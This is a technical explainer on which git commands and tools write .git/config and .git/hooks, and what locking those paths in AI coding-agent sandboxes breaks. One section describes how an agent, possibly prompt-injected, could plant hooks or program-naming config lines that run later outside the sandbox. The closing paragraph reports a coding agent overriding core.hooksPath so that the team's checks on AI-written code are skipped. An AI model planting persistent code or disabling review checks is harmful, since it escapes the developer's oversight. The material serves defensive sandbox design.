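# Which git operations write .git/config and .git/hooks, and what it costs to lock them

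## What do .git/config and .git/hooks contain, and why would anyone lock them?

Git is a version control system, a program that records successive states of a set of files, usually source code, so that people can return to earlier states and combine their work. The files are in an ordinary directory called the working tree. The recorded history and everything git needs to manage it are normally in a subdirectory called .git, which is the repository.

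The file .git/config holds the settings for one repository. The directory .git/hooks holds programs that git runs at certain events, such as just before a commit. AI coding agents are programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. Sandboxes for these agents often make .git/config, .git/hooks, or both unwritable.

### The .git directory

Most of .git is storage. The objects directory holds every version of every file and every commit. A commit records one state of the project, with a message and a link to the state before it. Git computes an object's name from its contents, so nobody can change an object without changing its name, and new work only adds objects. The refs directory holds names that point to these objects. For example, the branch main is a ref that holds the identifier of the latest commit on main. The HEAD file records which branch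 the developer has checked out, and the index file holds the snapshot that will go into the next commit.

In everyday work, `git add` writes objects and updates the index, and `git commit` writes more objects and moves the branch's ref forward. Neither command needs to change `.git/config` or `.git/hooks`, which control how git behaves and hold none of the project's history.

The .git entry can also be a plain text file that points to another directory. According to Git's manual page on repository layout, this is usually done for submodules and worktrees. A submodule is a separate git repository embedded at a path inside another. Its data, including its own config file and hooks directory, typically sits under .git/modules in the outer repository. A worktree is an extra working directory attached to the same repository, so a developer can have two branches checked out at the same time. Each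 worktree has its own HEAD and index, but all of them share one config file and, by default, one hooks directory. Locking these two therefore affects every worktree, and each submodule adds another pair to lock.

### A configuration file after a clone

The command `git clone` copies a repository from another place and writes the first version of .git/config. On Linux the result looks roughly like this, with explanatory comments added after the # signs:

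```
[core]
	repositoryformatversion = 0  # format of the data in .git
	filemode = true              # notice changes to the executable bit
	bare = false                 # a working tree exists
	logallrefupdates = true      # keep a log of where branches pointed
[remote "origin"]
	url = https://example.com/team/project.git
	fetch = +refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/origin/*
[branch "main"]
	remote = origin              # follow a branch on this remote...
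	merge = refs/heads/main      # ...namely its main branch
```

A name in square brackets opens a section, and a second name in quotation marks narrows it to a subsection. Joining the parts with dots gives the full name of a setting, so the address above is `remote.origin.url`.

The core section of .git/config describes the repository itself, and its first line gives the repository's format version. A git program that doesn't recognize that version must not operate on the repository, because doing so could destroy data. Git therefore has to read .git/config even for commands that change nothing, so a lock on the file must block writes but allow reads.

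A remote is a named address of another copy of the repository. Git calls the copy it cloned from `origin`. The `fetch` line beneath the address is a refspec, a rule for which branches to fetch or push and under what local names. This one maps every branch on the remote (everything under `refs/heads`) to a local name under `refs/remotes/origin`, so the remote's `main` becomes `origin/main`. With the plus sign, git accepts the remote's version even if someone has rewritten the branch's history.

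The last section records an upstream branch, the remote branch that a local branch follows. These two lines let a developer on main run `git pull` without arguments, and they let `git status` report, for example, that main is three commits ahead of origin/main.

None of the settings in this file specifies a program, but others that use the same syntax and can go in the same file do. The sample .git/config in Git's manual for the `git config` command includes a `diff.external` line with the path of a program that produces diffs, and a `core.gitproxy` line with a command for reaching a server. Both are old, ordinary features. A developer who prefers a different diff tool can set `diff.external` once and rarely think about it again.

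### The order in which git reads its settings

The repository's `.git/config` is one of several sources of Git settings. Git reads the sources in this table from top to bottom and uses the last value it finds for a setting.

| Scope | Where the values come from | Inside .git? |
|---|---|---|
| system | the machine-wide file, usually /etc/gitconfig | no |
| global | the user's own files, $XDG_CONFIG_HOME/git/config and then ~/.gitconfig | no |
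| local | .git/config | yes |
| worktree | config.worktree, if .git/config turns on `extensions.worktreeConfig` | yes |
| command | environment variables beginning with GIT_CONFIG_, then the `-c` option | no |

A developer might keep a private e-mail address in ~/.gitconfig and a work address in the .git/config of one project, so that commits in that project carry the work address. Some settings may occur several times, and git can collect all their values from all the files. `git config set` changes .git/config unless the user names another file or scope.

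A line in .git/config overrides the developer's settings for all repositories and the administrator's settings for the whole machine, so someone who can write to this file can override settings they can't edit directly. Even when .git/config is locked, anyone who can start git can still pass a setting with `-c`, though it lasts only for that command and whatever the command starts.

Git ignores certain security-relevant options in a repository's own .git/config. It accepts them only from the system, global and command scopes, which its developers call "protected configuration". The developer who defined the term explained in the commit message for a documentation change that someone who controls those scopes can already do plenty of harm without git, so ignoring them would gain little, whereas an attacker can get control of local configuration fairly easily. But git honours most options wherever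 it finds them, including ones that name programs, and a lock is meant in large part to make up for this.

### Hooks

A hook is a program that git runs when a specific event occurs. According to git's manual page on hooks, git looks in the hooks directory for a file named after the event and runs it if its executable bit is set. The hooks directory is .git/hooks unless `core.hooksPath` specifies another. A new repository normally has a few sample hooks there, which stay inactive until a developer removes the .sample suffix from their names.

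The events cover most everyday git use. A pre-commit hook runs before git makes a commit, and if it exits with an error, git abandons the commit. Teams use this to check code style or catch passwords before they are committed. Git runs post-checkout after a developer switches branches, post-merge after a successful merge (including the merge inside a `git pull`), and pre-push before it sends anything to a remote. The reference-transaction hook applies to the most commands, since any command that updates refs triggers it. The `--no-verify` option skips pre-commit, but a prepare-commit-msg hook still runs.

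Until Git 2.54 was released in April 2026, a hook had to be a file in the hooks directory. Git now also accepts hooks defined in configuration files. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) gives an example in which a section for a hook named "linter" sets `event` to pre-commit and `command` to the program that git should run. Such a section can go in the user's own configuration, the machine-wide file or .git/config. Several hooks can now share an event, and git runs them in the order it reads them, with the traditional script from the hooks directory last.

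The change makes it convenient to use the same check in many repositories. It also weakens any policy that assumes all of a repository's hooks are in .git/hooks. With Git 2.54 or later, `git commit` may run other hooks even if that directory contains only samples. The command `git hook list pre-commit` shows the configured hooks and the scope each comes from.

### Why people lock them

Suppose a coding agent works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits what the agent's processes can read, write or reach. Those limits end with the session, but any files the agent wrote into the repository remain. If one of them is a hook, git will run it the next time the developer commits, perhaps in an ordinary terminal with no sandbox and with all of the developer's own rights. The same goes for a program named in a line the agent added to git's configuration.

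Docker's *Isolation layers*, a documentation page for its agent sandboxes, warns that an agent in the mode that writes directly to the developer's files can change files that execute code when someone commits, pushes, builds or merely opens the project. These include Git hooks, build files, editor tasks and instructions for automated build servers. Docker advises users to review such files as they would a contribution from a stranger.

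There are two reasons to lock .git/config and .git/hooks but not a Makefile on the same list. First, `git diff` shows changes to a tracked Makefile, so a reviewer may notice them, but it never covers the contents of .git, and Docker tells users to list the hooks directory separately. Second, agents constantly edit build files as part of their work, while few coding tasks call for a new hook. Locking the two git paths closes only one route among several, but it disrupts relatively little work, and the alternative, a manual check after every session, is easy to forget.

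These risks exist even if the agent is not malicious. It may misunderstand a request, or it may follow instructions that someone planted in a web page or source file, an attack known as prompt injection. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites similar flaws that researchers disclosed in several coding agents in 2025 and 2026. The paper's proposed defence assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent, in which case it makes little sense to rely on the agent to limit what it writes.

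### Three scopes of lock

Locking a path here means setting a rule outside git that makes the operating system block writes to that path. Git's own lock files, such as config.lock, are unrelated; git creates them briefly while it updates another file. People lock repositories at three different scopes.

A whole-directory lock stops the agent from writing to anything under .git. Commey's prototype has a rule like this. Docker's clone mode makes the entire project read-only, including the working tree, and gives the agent a private copy to work in. With a whole-directory lock, nobody has to work out which files inside .git are dangerous. But .git also holds the objects, refs and index, so an agent confined to the locked repository can read the history but cannot stage a file or make a commit.

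A two-path lock covers only .git/config and .git/hooks. The agent can still stage, commit and create branches because the rest of .git stays writable, but it cannot add settings or hooks to the locked paths. This compromise raises most of the practical questions because it is meant to leave normal work alone, and it mostly does, but it still blocks some of it.

Locking only .git/hooks disturbs the fewest commands but also protects the least, because it leaves the configuration open. The configuration can name programs for git to run, point git to a different hooks directory and, since Git 2.54, define hooks itself. A hooks-only lock works against an agent that leaves a stray script in the default directory by mistake, but it seems at best a partial measure against one that is following an attacker's instructions.

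All three have the same problem, which is that git and other tools have legitimate reasons to write to these paths. A developer who runs `git remote add`, `git push -u` or `git submodule init` causes git to write to .git/config, whether or not they know it. Hook managers such as husky, which install and update a project's hooks, need to change the hooks directory or the setting that locates it. The operating system can't distinguish a write that records an upstream branch from one that names a program to run, so a lock blocks both.

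## Which git commands write the repository configuration?

Git writes to .git/config when it needs to store information about a repository that isn't part of the project's history, such as the address of another copy, the remote branch that a local branch follows, or the submodules a developer wants on this machine. Some commands are meant to do this, such as `git remote add`, which records a new remote. Others do it as a side effect. For example, `git switch` changes branches but can also add two settings. Under a lock, side effects cause more surprise than intended writes because they happen during work that seems unrelated to configuration.

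`git config set`, `git config unset` and `git config edit` change whichever settings the user chooses. Most other commands that write the configuration change only a small, fixed set of keys. In the key names below, NAME is the name of a remote, branch or submodule.

### Creating a repository

`git init` writes the core section: `core.repositoryformatversion`, `core.filemode`, `core.bare` and, if the repository has a working tree, `core.logallrefupdates`. It also tests the file system and adds settings to suit it. On macOS and Windows, for example, it usually adds `core.ignorecase`, because README and readme are the same file there. Running `git init` again in an existing repository is harmless, but it sets `core.filemode` and `core.bare` again, so it rewrites the file even if nothing in it changes.

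`git clone` does the same and then adds `remote.origin.url`, `remote.origin.fetch` and the two upstream lines for the first branch. Several options alter or extend these lines:

- `--single-branch`, which `--depth` implies, narrows the refspec to one branch.
- `--no-tags` adds `remote.origin.tagOpt`.
- `--recurse-submodules` adds `submodule.active`, which tells git which submodules to use.
- `-c KEY=VALUE` after the word `clone` stores that setting in the new repository for good, unlike the temporary `-c` that goes before it.

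The developer's own settings can also add a line to `.git/config`. Hamano's *Make git-clone respect branch.autosetuprebase* (2009) made `git clone` set up its first branch with the code that `git branch` uses. A developer who sets `branch.autoSetupRebase` to `always` in `~/.gitconfig` therefore gets `branch.main.rebase = true` in every new clone.

A partial clone leaves out some objects, usually the contents of files, and downloads them when a command needs them. `git clone --filter=blob:none` sets `remote.origin.promisor` to true, records the filter in `remote.origin.partialclonefilter` and raises the repository's format version to 1. Git continues to need the promisor setting after the clone, because without it Git would treat a missing object as corruption.

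These commands normally run before anyone has locked the new repository's files. The commands below run later, often many times.

### Remotes

Suppose a colleague, Alice, has her own copy of the project, and a developer wants to look at her branches. The command is `git remote add alice https://example.com/alice/project.git`. In the listing below, lines without a plus sign were in the file before, and lines with one are new:

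```
 [branch "main"]
 	remote = origin
 	merge = refs/heads/main
+[remote "alice"]
+	url = https://example.com/alice/project.git
+	fetch = +refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/alice/*
```

In the source code on Git's development branch as of May 2026, `git remote` writes the address first and the refspec in a separate update. Options can change what git writes after the address. With `-t BRANCH`, git writes a refspec for that branch alone, and developers can repeat the option to add more branches. `--tags` and `--no-tags` set `remote.NAME.tagOpt`. A push mirror, a remote that should always receive an exact copy of everything, gets `remote.NAME.mirror = true` and no fetch refspec. The `-f` option, which fetches immediately, and the `-m` option, which stores the remote's default branch as a ref, add no configuration.

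`git remote set-url` changes `remote.NAME.url`, or `remote.NAME.pushurl` with `--push`. Developers use it when a project moves to another server or they switch from HTTPS to SSH. A remote can have several URLs, so `--add` appends one and `--delete` removes those that match a pattern.

`git remote rename` changes much more of the configuration. Git renames the remote's section, then replaces the old name in each refspec that stores branches under `refs/remotes/OLD/`. It also updates `branch.NAME.remote` and `branch.NAME.pushRemote` wherever they are set to the old name. (`pushRemote` lets developers push a branch to a different place from where they pull it.) Normally it updates `remote.pushDefault`, the repository-wide default for pushes, too. If that default comes from the user's own configuration file or the machine-wide one, git leaves the file alone and warns that it now names a remote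 that doesn't exist.

If origin has one refspec and twenty branches follow it, renaming origin takes 23 separate updates of .git/config: one for the section's name, two for the refspec and one for each branch.

`git remote remove` also edits the branch sections. It deletes `branch.NAME.remote` and `branch.NAME.merge` for every branch that follows the remote, and any `branch.NAME.pushRemote` that names it. It then deletes the remote-tracking branches (the local records of the remote's branches under refs/remotes), except those that another remote also uses. Finally, it deletes the remote's own section and clears `remote.pushDefault` if the repository's configuration set it to this remote.

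`git remote set-head` normally doesn't write configuration, because the default branch of a remote is a ref. The exception is when `remote.NAME.followRemoteHEAD` is `always`, which makes each fetch update that ref to match the server. In that case, `set-head` changes the value to `warn` so that the next fetch won't undo the developer's choice. `git remote show`, `get-url` and `prune` write no configuration.

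### Does a fetch rewrite the refspecs?

`git fetch` reads the refspecs in .git/config but doesn't update them when new branches appear on the server. It writes its results to the objects directory, the refs and a file called FETCH_HEAD. In Git's source, `git remote update` only assembles a `git fetch` command and runs it, so it doesn't change the refspecs either.

The belief probably comes from the output of `git fetch`. When a colleague, Alice, pushes a new branch, the next fetch prints a line such as `[new branch] parser-fix -> alice/parser-fix`, which looks like a new rule. The existing rule `+refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/alice/*` already covers every branch Alice might create, so git only adds a ref.

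A clone made with `--single-branch` might have a refspec that covers only main. If the developer then runs `git fetch origin release`, git downloads the branch and records it in FETCH_HEAD, but it doesn't create origin/release, and the next plain `git fetch` skips the branch. To track the branch permanently, the developer has to add a refspec for it with `git remote set-branches --add origin release`. Without `--add`, `set-branches` replaces all of the remote's fetch refspecs with new ones for the branches named on the command line.

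Developers also edit `remote.NAME.fetch` by hand. A common addition for GitHub repositories is `+refs/pull/*/head:refs/remotes/origin/pr/*`, which makes every fetch download the project's pull requests.

Two options make a fetch write configuration, though neither changes a refspec. `git fetch --set-upstream` records an upstream branch. `git fetch --filter` can turn an ordinary repository into a partial clone, in which case git writes the same keys as `git clone --filter`.

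### Upstream branches

Alice's repository has a branch called parser-fix. After fetching from her remote, the developer runs `git switch -c parser-fix alice/parser-fix` to start a local branch from it:

```
 [remote "alice"]
 	url = https://example.com/alice/project.git
 	fetch = +refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/alice/*
+[branch "parser-fix"]
+	remote = alice
+	merge = refs/heads/parser-fix
```

Creating a local branch from a remote one also writes two settings to `.git/config`. This happens with `git checkout -b` and `git branch`. It also happens with plain `git switch parser-fix` if no local branch has that name and exactly one remote has a branch that does, because git then creates the local branch from the remote one.

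The setting `branch.autoSetupMerge` controls this. Git's documentation gives it five values:

| Value | When git records an upstream branch for a new branch |
|---|---|
| `false` | never automatically |
| `true` (default) | when the branch starts from a remote-tracking branch |
| `always` | when it starts from a remote-tracking branch or a local one |
| `inherit` | when the starting branch has an upstream branch, which git copies |
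| `simple` | when it starts from a remote-tracking branch of the same name |

Under the default setting, `git switch -c fix` run on the local main writes nothing to .git/config, while `git switch -c fix origin/main` writes two lines, even if both commands start from the same commit. The `--track` and `--no-track` options override the setting for one branch.

If the upstream branch is itself local, git writes a single dot for the remote, meaning this repository. If a developer tries to set a branch as its own upstream, git prints a warning and writes nothing. With `branch.autoSetupRebase` turned on, git adds a third line, `branch.NAME.rebase = true`, which makes `git pull` replay the developer's commits on top of the new ones instead of merging. `branch.autoSetupRebase` defaults to `never`.

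A branch that started locally usually gets its upstream branch at the first push. `git push -u origin fix` sends the commits, then writes `branch.fix.remote` and `branch.fix.merge`. Without `-u`, a bare `git push` on such a branch normally stops with an error and suggests the longer command. Git 2.37, released in 2022, added the option `push.autoSetupRemote`. When it is true, a bare `git push` acts as if `-u` were given, provided the branch has no upstream branch and git is in one of its usual push modes. The same command can therefore write to .git/config for one developer and not for another.

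`git branch --set-upstream-to` (or `-u`) sets the same two keys directly, and `git branch --unset-upstream` removes them. `git pull --set-upstream origin main` sets them for the current branch after a successful fetch.

These lines affect where later pushes go. *Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed*, a blog post about running coding agents in Docker containers, describes using a script, git-wtadd, to create a worktree with a new branch, feature-x, from origin/main. Git recorded main as the upstream branch, so the configuration contained `branch.feature-x.merge = refs/heads/main`. The author then pushed from GitKraken, a graphical git program, which followed the setting and pushed to main without a warning. Git's command line, in its default push mode, refuses a `git push` without arguments when the local and upstream branch names differ.

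The author changed the script to run `git branch --unset-upstream` whenever the names don't match, and now makes the first push with `git push -u origin HEAD`. That works, but it takes three rounds of configuration writes for one new branch, because Git records the wrong upstream branch, the script removes it, and the push records the right one. Creating the branch with `--no-track`, or setting `branch.autoSetupMerge` to `simple` in ~/.gitconfig, would avoid the first two. Either suits a repository where agents create many short-lived branches from main, whether or not anyone locks it.

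### Renaming, copying and deleting branches

Git stores all its information about a branch, apart from the commits and log, in one section of the configuration. Renaming a branch with `git branch -m` also renames that section, and copying a branch with `git branch -c` copies it. Git's test suite checks that a setting can no longer be found under the old name after a rename.

Deleting a branch also touches `.git/config`, which is easier to overlook because `git branch -d` seems to be only about refs. When Git deletes a branch, its `delete_branch_config` function removes the whole `branch.NAME` section. Git attempts this for every local branch it deletes, including one that never had an upstream. An agent that cleans up by deleting a merged branch therefore touches `.git/config` even if none of its earlier actions wrote there.

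`git branch --edit-description` opens an editor and saves the text as `branch.NAME.description`. According to the `git branch` manual page, other commands reuse the text, such as `git format-patch`, which prepares commits for e-mailing. The description stays on the developer's machine unless one of these commands includes it in its output, so a team can't rely on it to share notes about a branch.

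### Submodules

`git submodule init` copies submodule addresses into .git/config from .gitmodules, a tracked file at the top of the working tree that everyone who clones the project gets. Git doesn't act on the addresses until the developer approves them by running this command. The developer can then change the copies in .git/config without affecting anyone else.

Suppose .gitmodules lists a submodule at lib/lexer with the address `../lexer.git`, a relative address meaning "next to the main project on the same server". On the branch main, `git submodule init` changes the end of the example file as follows:

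```
 [branch "parser-fix"]
 	remote = alice
 	merge = refs/heads/parser-fix
+[submodule "lib/lexer"]
+	active = true
+	url = https://example.com/team/lexer.git
```

Git worked out the full address from origin because main follows a branch there. On parser-fix, which follows a branch on Alice's remote, the same command would have produced `https://example.com/alice/lexer.git`, which may not exist. Git's manual page for `git submodule` defines the default remote as the one whose branch the current branch follows. The upstream lines that `git switch` adds as a side effect can therefore change what a later command writes.

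The command also copies `submodule.NAME.update`, which controls how git updates the submodule, if .gitmodules contains it. The value can be an ordinary method such as `merge`, but in .git/config it can also be an exclamation mark followed by any shell command, which git runs during `git submodule update`. Git never copies a shell command from .gitmodules, because anyone who could commit to the project could then run programs on its users' machines. Someone who can write .git/config directly can still set one.

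`git submodule init` doesn't overwrite existing values in `.git/config`, so running it again for an initialized submodule adds nothing. Developers often run `git submodule update --init` instead, which initializes submodules and clones any that are missing. Each clone has its own configuration file, with core and remote sections and a `core.worktree` line that points to the submodule's files. A later plain `git submodule update` normally leaves both the parent repository's and the submodule's configuration files unchanged.

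The remaining subcommands divide their writes among .gitmodules, .git/config and the submodule's own configuration:

- `git submodule add` records a new submodule in .gitmodules for everyone else. It also writes `submodule.NAME.url` and, unless `submodule.active` already covers the submodule, `submodule.NAME.active` to .git/config.
- `git submodule sync` copies changed addresses from .gitmodules into .git/config and into the submodule's configuration. It skips submodules that have no address in .git/config.
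- `git submodule set-url` changes .gitmodules and then performs the same synchronization.
- `git submodule deinit` deletes the whole submodule.NAME section, together with the submodule's files in the working tree.
- `git submodule absorbgitdirs` moves a submodule's repository into .git/modules, if it is still inside the submodule's own directory, and sets `core.worktree` there. It doesn't need to edit the outer .git/config.

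`git submodule set-branch` is the odd one out: it changes only .gitmodules.

### Sparse checkouts, maintenance and worktrees

`git sparse-checkout set`, which limits the working tree to chosen directories, writes to .git/config the first time it is used. It sets `extensions.worktreeConfig` to true there, then stores the sparse checkout settings, such as `core.sparseCheckout`, in .git/config.worktree. Later changes to the choice of directories don't normally touch .git/config.

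`git maintenance register` registers a repository for background maintenance, such as packing its objects overnight. It sets `maintenance.auto` to false in .git/config, which stops git from running this maintenance during ordinary commands, and adds `maintenance.strategy` if the repository has none. It also adds the repository's path to the user's configuration. `git maintenance start` registers the current repository and sets up the schedule, so it writes the same keys.

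`git worktree add` writes its records under .git/worktrees and usually doesn't change the shared configuration. It does change it when creating a branch from a remote-tracking branch, as in the GitKraken case, because the usual rules for upstream branches apply. With `--relative-paths`, which lets people move the repository and its worktrees together, git sets `extensions.relativeWorktrees` and, if necessary, raises the format version so that older programs don't misread the paths.

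### Commands that write no configuration

Most everyday git work doesn't write to .git/config. `git add`, `git commit`, `git merge`, `git rebase`, `git cherry-pick`, `git stash`, `git reset`, `git restore` and `git tag` all leave it unchanged. Git records an unfinished merge or rebase in temporary files elsewhere in .git. `git status`, `git log` and `git diff` only read the configuration. Switching to an existing local branch doesn't change it either, nor does creating a branch from a local one under the default settings.

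A fetch, pull or push also doesn't write the repository configuration if it runs without `--set-upstream` or `--filter` and, for a push, if `push.autoSetupRemote` is off or the branch already has an upstream configured. This list covers only git's own behaviour, so a commit can still lead to a write if it runs a hook that uses `git config` to change a setting.

`git commit` can lead indirectly to a write to .git/config, often in new containers. If the developer's name and e-mail address are not set, the commit stops and git prints commands to set them with `--global`, which writes to the user's own file. The message also includes the option of omitting `--global` to set the identity for this repository only, and a person or agent who does this adds `user.name` and `user.email` to .git/config.

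### Programs that write configuration on the user's behalf

GitHub's command-line tool, gh, runs many git commands and adds its own settings. `gh repo set-default` records in `remote.NAME.gh-resolved` which remote gh should treat as the main project. `gh pr checkout` fetches a pull request, which is a change someone has proposed on GitHub, and creates a local branch with an upstream branch. If the change comes from a copy of the project for which the developer has no remote, gh can write that copy's address directly into `branch.NAME.remote`. `gh repo fork --remote` renames origin to upstream and adds a new origin, so it makes the same wide edit as any other remote rename.

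The code editor VS Code also writes to the repository configuration. Its Publish Branch button performs a push that records an upstream branch. The editor stores a key of its own, `branch.NAME.vscode-merge-base`, when it works out which branch to compare the current one with. It can do this while preparing its display, without any command from the developer. Git ignores keys it doesn't recognize but keeps them, and `git branch -d` removes them with the rest of the branch's section.

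Magit, a git client inside the Emacs editor, has menus for changing branch settings. According to Magit's *Branch Git Variables*, these commands always change the repository's own values, so a user who wants a setting to apply everywhere has to use the command line. Changing what looks like a general preference in one of these menus therefore edits .git/config. Other tools write to this file only when a developer installs them in a project. Husky sets `core.hooksPath`, and Git LFS, which keeps large files outside the repository, can store its own settings there.

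Any program that can start git can also run `git config`, so a complete list of programs that write to the repository configuration is impossible. The table below lists git's own commands that write to it. In the table, "upstream keys" means `branch.NAME.remote` and `branch.NAME.merge`, plus `branch.NAME.rebase` if `branch.autoSetupRebase` requires it.

| Command | Keys written in .git/config | Purpose or side effect |
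|---|---|---|
| `git config set`, `unset`, `edit` | any | purpose |
| `git init` | `core.*`, sometimes `extensions.*` | purpose |
| `git clone` | `core.*`, `remote.origin.url`, `remote.origin.fetch`, upstream keys | purpose |
| `git clone --filter`, `git fetch --filter` | `remote.NAME.promisor`, `remote.NAME.partialclonefilter`, format version | side effect |
| `git remote add` | `remote.NAME.url`, `.fetch`; with options `.tagOpt`, `.mirror` | purpose |
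| `git remote set-url` | `remote.NAME.url` or `.pushurl` | purpose |
| `git remote set-branches` | `remote.NAME.fetch` | purpose |
| `git remote rename`, `remove` | the remote.NAME section, `remote.pushDefault` | purpose |
| the same two commands | `branch.NAME.remote`, `.pushRemote`; for `remove` also `.merge` | side effect |
| `git remote set-head` | `remote.NAME.followRemoteHEAD`, only if it was `always` | side effect |
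| `git branch --set-upstream-to`, `--unset-upstream` | upstream keys | purpose |
| `git switch -c`, `git checkout -b`, `git branch` or `git worktree add -b` from a remote-tracking branch | upstream keys | side effect |
| `git push -u`, `git fetch --set-upstream`, `git pull --set-upstream` | upstream keys | purpose of the option |
| `git push` with `push.autoSetupRemote` on and no upstream branch | upstream keys | side effect |
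| `git branch -m`, `-c`, `-d` | the whole branch.NAME section | side effect |
| `git branch --edit-description` | `branch.NAME.description` | purpose |
| `git submodule init` | `submodule.NAME.url`, `.active`, sometimes `.update` | purpose |
| `git submodule update --init` | same as `git submodule init` | side effect |
| `git submodule add` | `submodule.NAME.url`, usually `.active` | side effect |
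| `git submodule sync`, `set-url` | `submodule.NAME.url` | purpose |
| `git submodule deinit` | the whole submodule.NAME section | purpose |
| `git sparse-checkout set`, first use | `extensions.worktreeConfig` | side effect |
| `git maintenance register`, `start` | `maintenance.auto`, `maintenance.strategy` | purpose for `register`, side effect for `start` |
| `git worktree add --relative-paths` | `extensions.relativeWorktrees`, format version | side effect |

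## What writes to the hooks directory?

Git writes to .git/hooks when it creates a repository and almost never afterwards. Most later writes come from hook managers and other tools that a project uses. Some write once per clone, while others try to write again whenever someone installs packages, makes a commit or stages a large file. Husky, one of the best-known hook managers, now changes a setting in .git/config instead of writing to .git/hooks, so locking only .git/hooks doesn't affect it.

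### Files that git copies from a template

When Git creates a .git directory, it copies in the contents of a template directory, normally /usr/share/git-core/templates, except entries whose names begin with a dot. Most of the files are sample hooks. One revision of Git's source has thirteen, from applypatch-msg.sample to update.sample.

A developer can supply a different template directory. According to Git's manual page for `git init`, git uses the first of these that it finds:

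1. the `--template` option, which `git clone` also accepts
2. the environment variable GIT_TEMPLATE_DIR
3. the setting `init.templateDir`
4. the default directory

An empty option, `--template=`, copies nothing. The new repository then has no hooks directory until another program creates one.

A custom template can contain active hooks, which then appear in every repository the developer creates or clones. Git runs a post-checkout hook at the end of a clone, before the developer has looked at the project. Git therefore ignores `init.templateDir` in a repository's own .git/config. According to the message for a commit that changed Git's test script *t7400 submodule basic*, a small flaw in `git clone` could otherwise let an attacker choose the template and run code on the user's machine.

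Git writes to .git/hooks only when it creates a repository or when someone runs `git init` again in an existing one. The main reason to rerun it, according to the manual, is to pick up new templates. In Git's source code, the copying function skips any file that already exists, so it never overwrites a hook, but it does restore deleted samples.

If .git/hooks is locked, a second `git init` gets past the template-copying step as long as no template file is missing. If one is missing, for example because a newer version of git added a sample, git stops with a "cannot copy" error and exit status 128. Git copies templates before it writes any settings, so .git/config doesn't change.

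When `git submodule update --init` clones a submodule, git copies the templates into that submodule's own hooks directory, such as `.git/modules/lib/lexer/hooks`, as it does for any clone. The outer `.git/hooks` doesn't change. `git worktree add` copies no templates, since worktrees share the main repository's hooks directory.

### pre-commit

The hook manager pre-commit, written in Python, has the same name as the event it mostly serves. A project lists its checks in a tracked file, .pre-commit-config.yaml, and each developer runs `pre-commit install` once after cloning. The command writes a short script to .git/hooks/pre-commit. Its main lines look roughly like this:

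```
#!/usr/bin/env bash
INSTALL_PYTHON=/home/dev/project/venv/bin/python
ARGS=(hook-impl --config=.pre-commit-config.yaml --hook-type=pre-commit)
...
exec "$INSTALL_PYTHON" -mpre_commit "${ARGS[@]}"
```

The script starts the pre-commit program, which reads the list of checks at every commit, so a team can add a linter or update its version without anyone touching .git/hooks. Developers need to run the installer again only when the project starts to use another event, such as pre-push. The script also records the path to Python on the machine where the installer ran. In a container without that path, it looks for a `pre-commit` command instead, and the commit fails if there is none.

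The FAQ for prek, a newer program that reads the same configuration file as pre-commit, describes both tools' scripts as shims. According to the FAQ, prek installs shims for the events listed in the `--hook-type` option or in `default_install_hook_types` in the configuration, and installs only the pre-commit shim if neither is set. If the developer already has a hook for the event, pre-commit renames it to `pre-commit.legacy` and still runs it alongside the project's checks.

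When the operating system blocks the write, pre-commit prints "An unexpected error has occurred" with the system's error, saves a log in the user's cache directory and exits with status 3. A setup script that stops at the first error will stop there. If the script continues, later commits succeed without the checks, and git prints no warning.

The installer also fails if `core.hooksPath` has a value. It prints "Cowardly refusing to install hooks with `core.hooksPath` set", suggests `git config --unset-all core.hooksPath`, and exits with status 1. According to one answer to Hữu Tuân's question about this message (*cowardly refusing to install hooks with core hookspath set*, 2021), the value may be in the user's global configuration, and removing it there takes a second command. If the value is in a locked .git/config, the suggested command also fails, and someone has to remove the setting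 from outside the lock.

prek refuses only if the value of `core.hooksPath` comes entirely from outside the repository. According to a comment in prek's source, the alternatives to refusing are to write into a directory that may belong to other repositories too, or to change the user's git configuration. Either would affect something outside the repository. When the repository's own configuration sets `core.hooksPath`, prek writes its shim to that directory. This seems the better rule for a project that chose its hooks directory on purpose, but it means prek may write somewhere a lock on .git/hooks doesn't cover.

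### husky

Husky is a hook manager for JavaScript projects. Up to version 4, developers listed their hooks in package.json. Installing husky with npm put a script in .git/hooks for every git hook, including those not listed, and each script looked up the configuration when it ran. Husky's post on the redesign calls this an indirection. The alternative was to generate scripts only for the listed hooks, but these could become outdated when the configuration changed, and husky had no reliable way to detect when to regenerate them.

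Git 2.9, released in 2016, offered a way out with `core.hooksPath`. Current versions of husky keep the hooks as ordinary scripts in .husky, a tracked directory in the working tree, and change one line in .git/config:

```
 [core]
 	repositoryformatversion = 0
+	hooksPath = .husky/_
```

Husky's documentation for version 8 gives the value of core.hooksPath as .husky, while version 9 uses the subdirectory .husky/_. Husky generates small starter scripts there and tells git not to track them. When a developer commits, git runs .husky/_/pre-commit, which runs the team's script in .husky/pre-commit.

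Most developers never type the command that makes this change. Projects that use Husky normally have the line `"prepare": "husky"` in package.json, and npm runs that script at the end of `npm ci`, the stricter version of install for build servers, and of `npm install` when no package is named. Husky then runs `git config` again, even if the value is already right. If an agent reinstalls the project's packages five times in a session, Husky tries to write .git/config five times and never tries to write .git/hooks.

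If .git/config is locked, husky 9 prints git's error and stops before it creates .husky/_. It still exits with status 0, so npm reports a successful installation. In a fresh clone, the developer can easily miss the error, and their commits then skip the team's checks. If husky ran before the file was locked, the setting and the starter scripts already exist, so the hooks keep working and the only effect is an error message at each install.

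The documentation for Husky 9 recommends setting the environment variable `HUSKY=0` on build servers and in Docker to avoid installing the hooks. This also prevents the error under a lock. But it also stops husky's hooks from running, so it suits a session where nobody expects them to.

Git normally resolves a relative `core.hooksPath`, such as `.husky/_`, from the root of the working tree. A new worktree shares the setting but doesn't contain the untracked `.husky/_` directory, so husky's hooks don't run in that worktree until someone installs the packages there.

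The `core.hooksPath` setting can also remain after a developer removes husky. *Unset Git Hookspath* describes a commit hook in .git/hooks that stopped working after a brief experiment with husky, because Git was still looking in husky's directory. Running `git config --unset core.hooksPath` fixed it. Under a two-path lock, the developer would have to unlock .git/config before running that command.

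### Tools that compete for core.hooksPath

Git uses only one value of `core.hooksPath` at a time, so when two tools set it, only one tool's hooks run, unless they call the other's. A user of the code editor Cursor reports such a conflict in *Cloud agent skipping custom git hooks*. Cursor's cloud agent sets `core.hooksPath` to its own directory, so git silently skips the project's husky hooks, including checks the team relies on to vet AI-written code. If the agent then runs `npm install`, husky sets the value back and Cursor's own hooks stop running.

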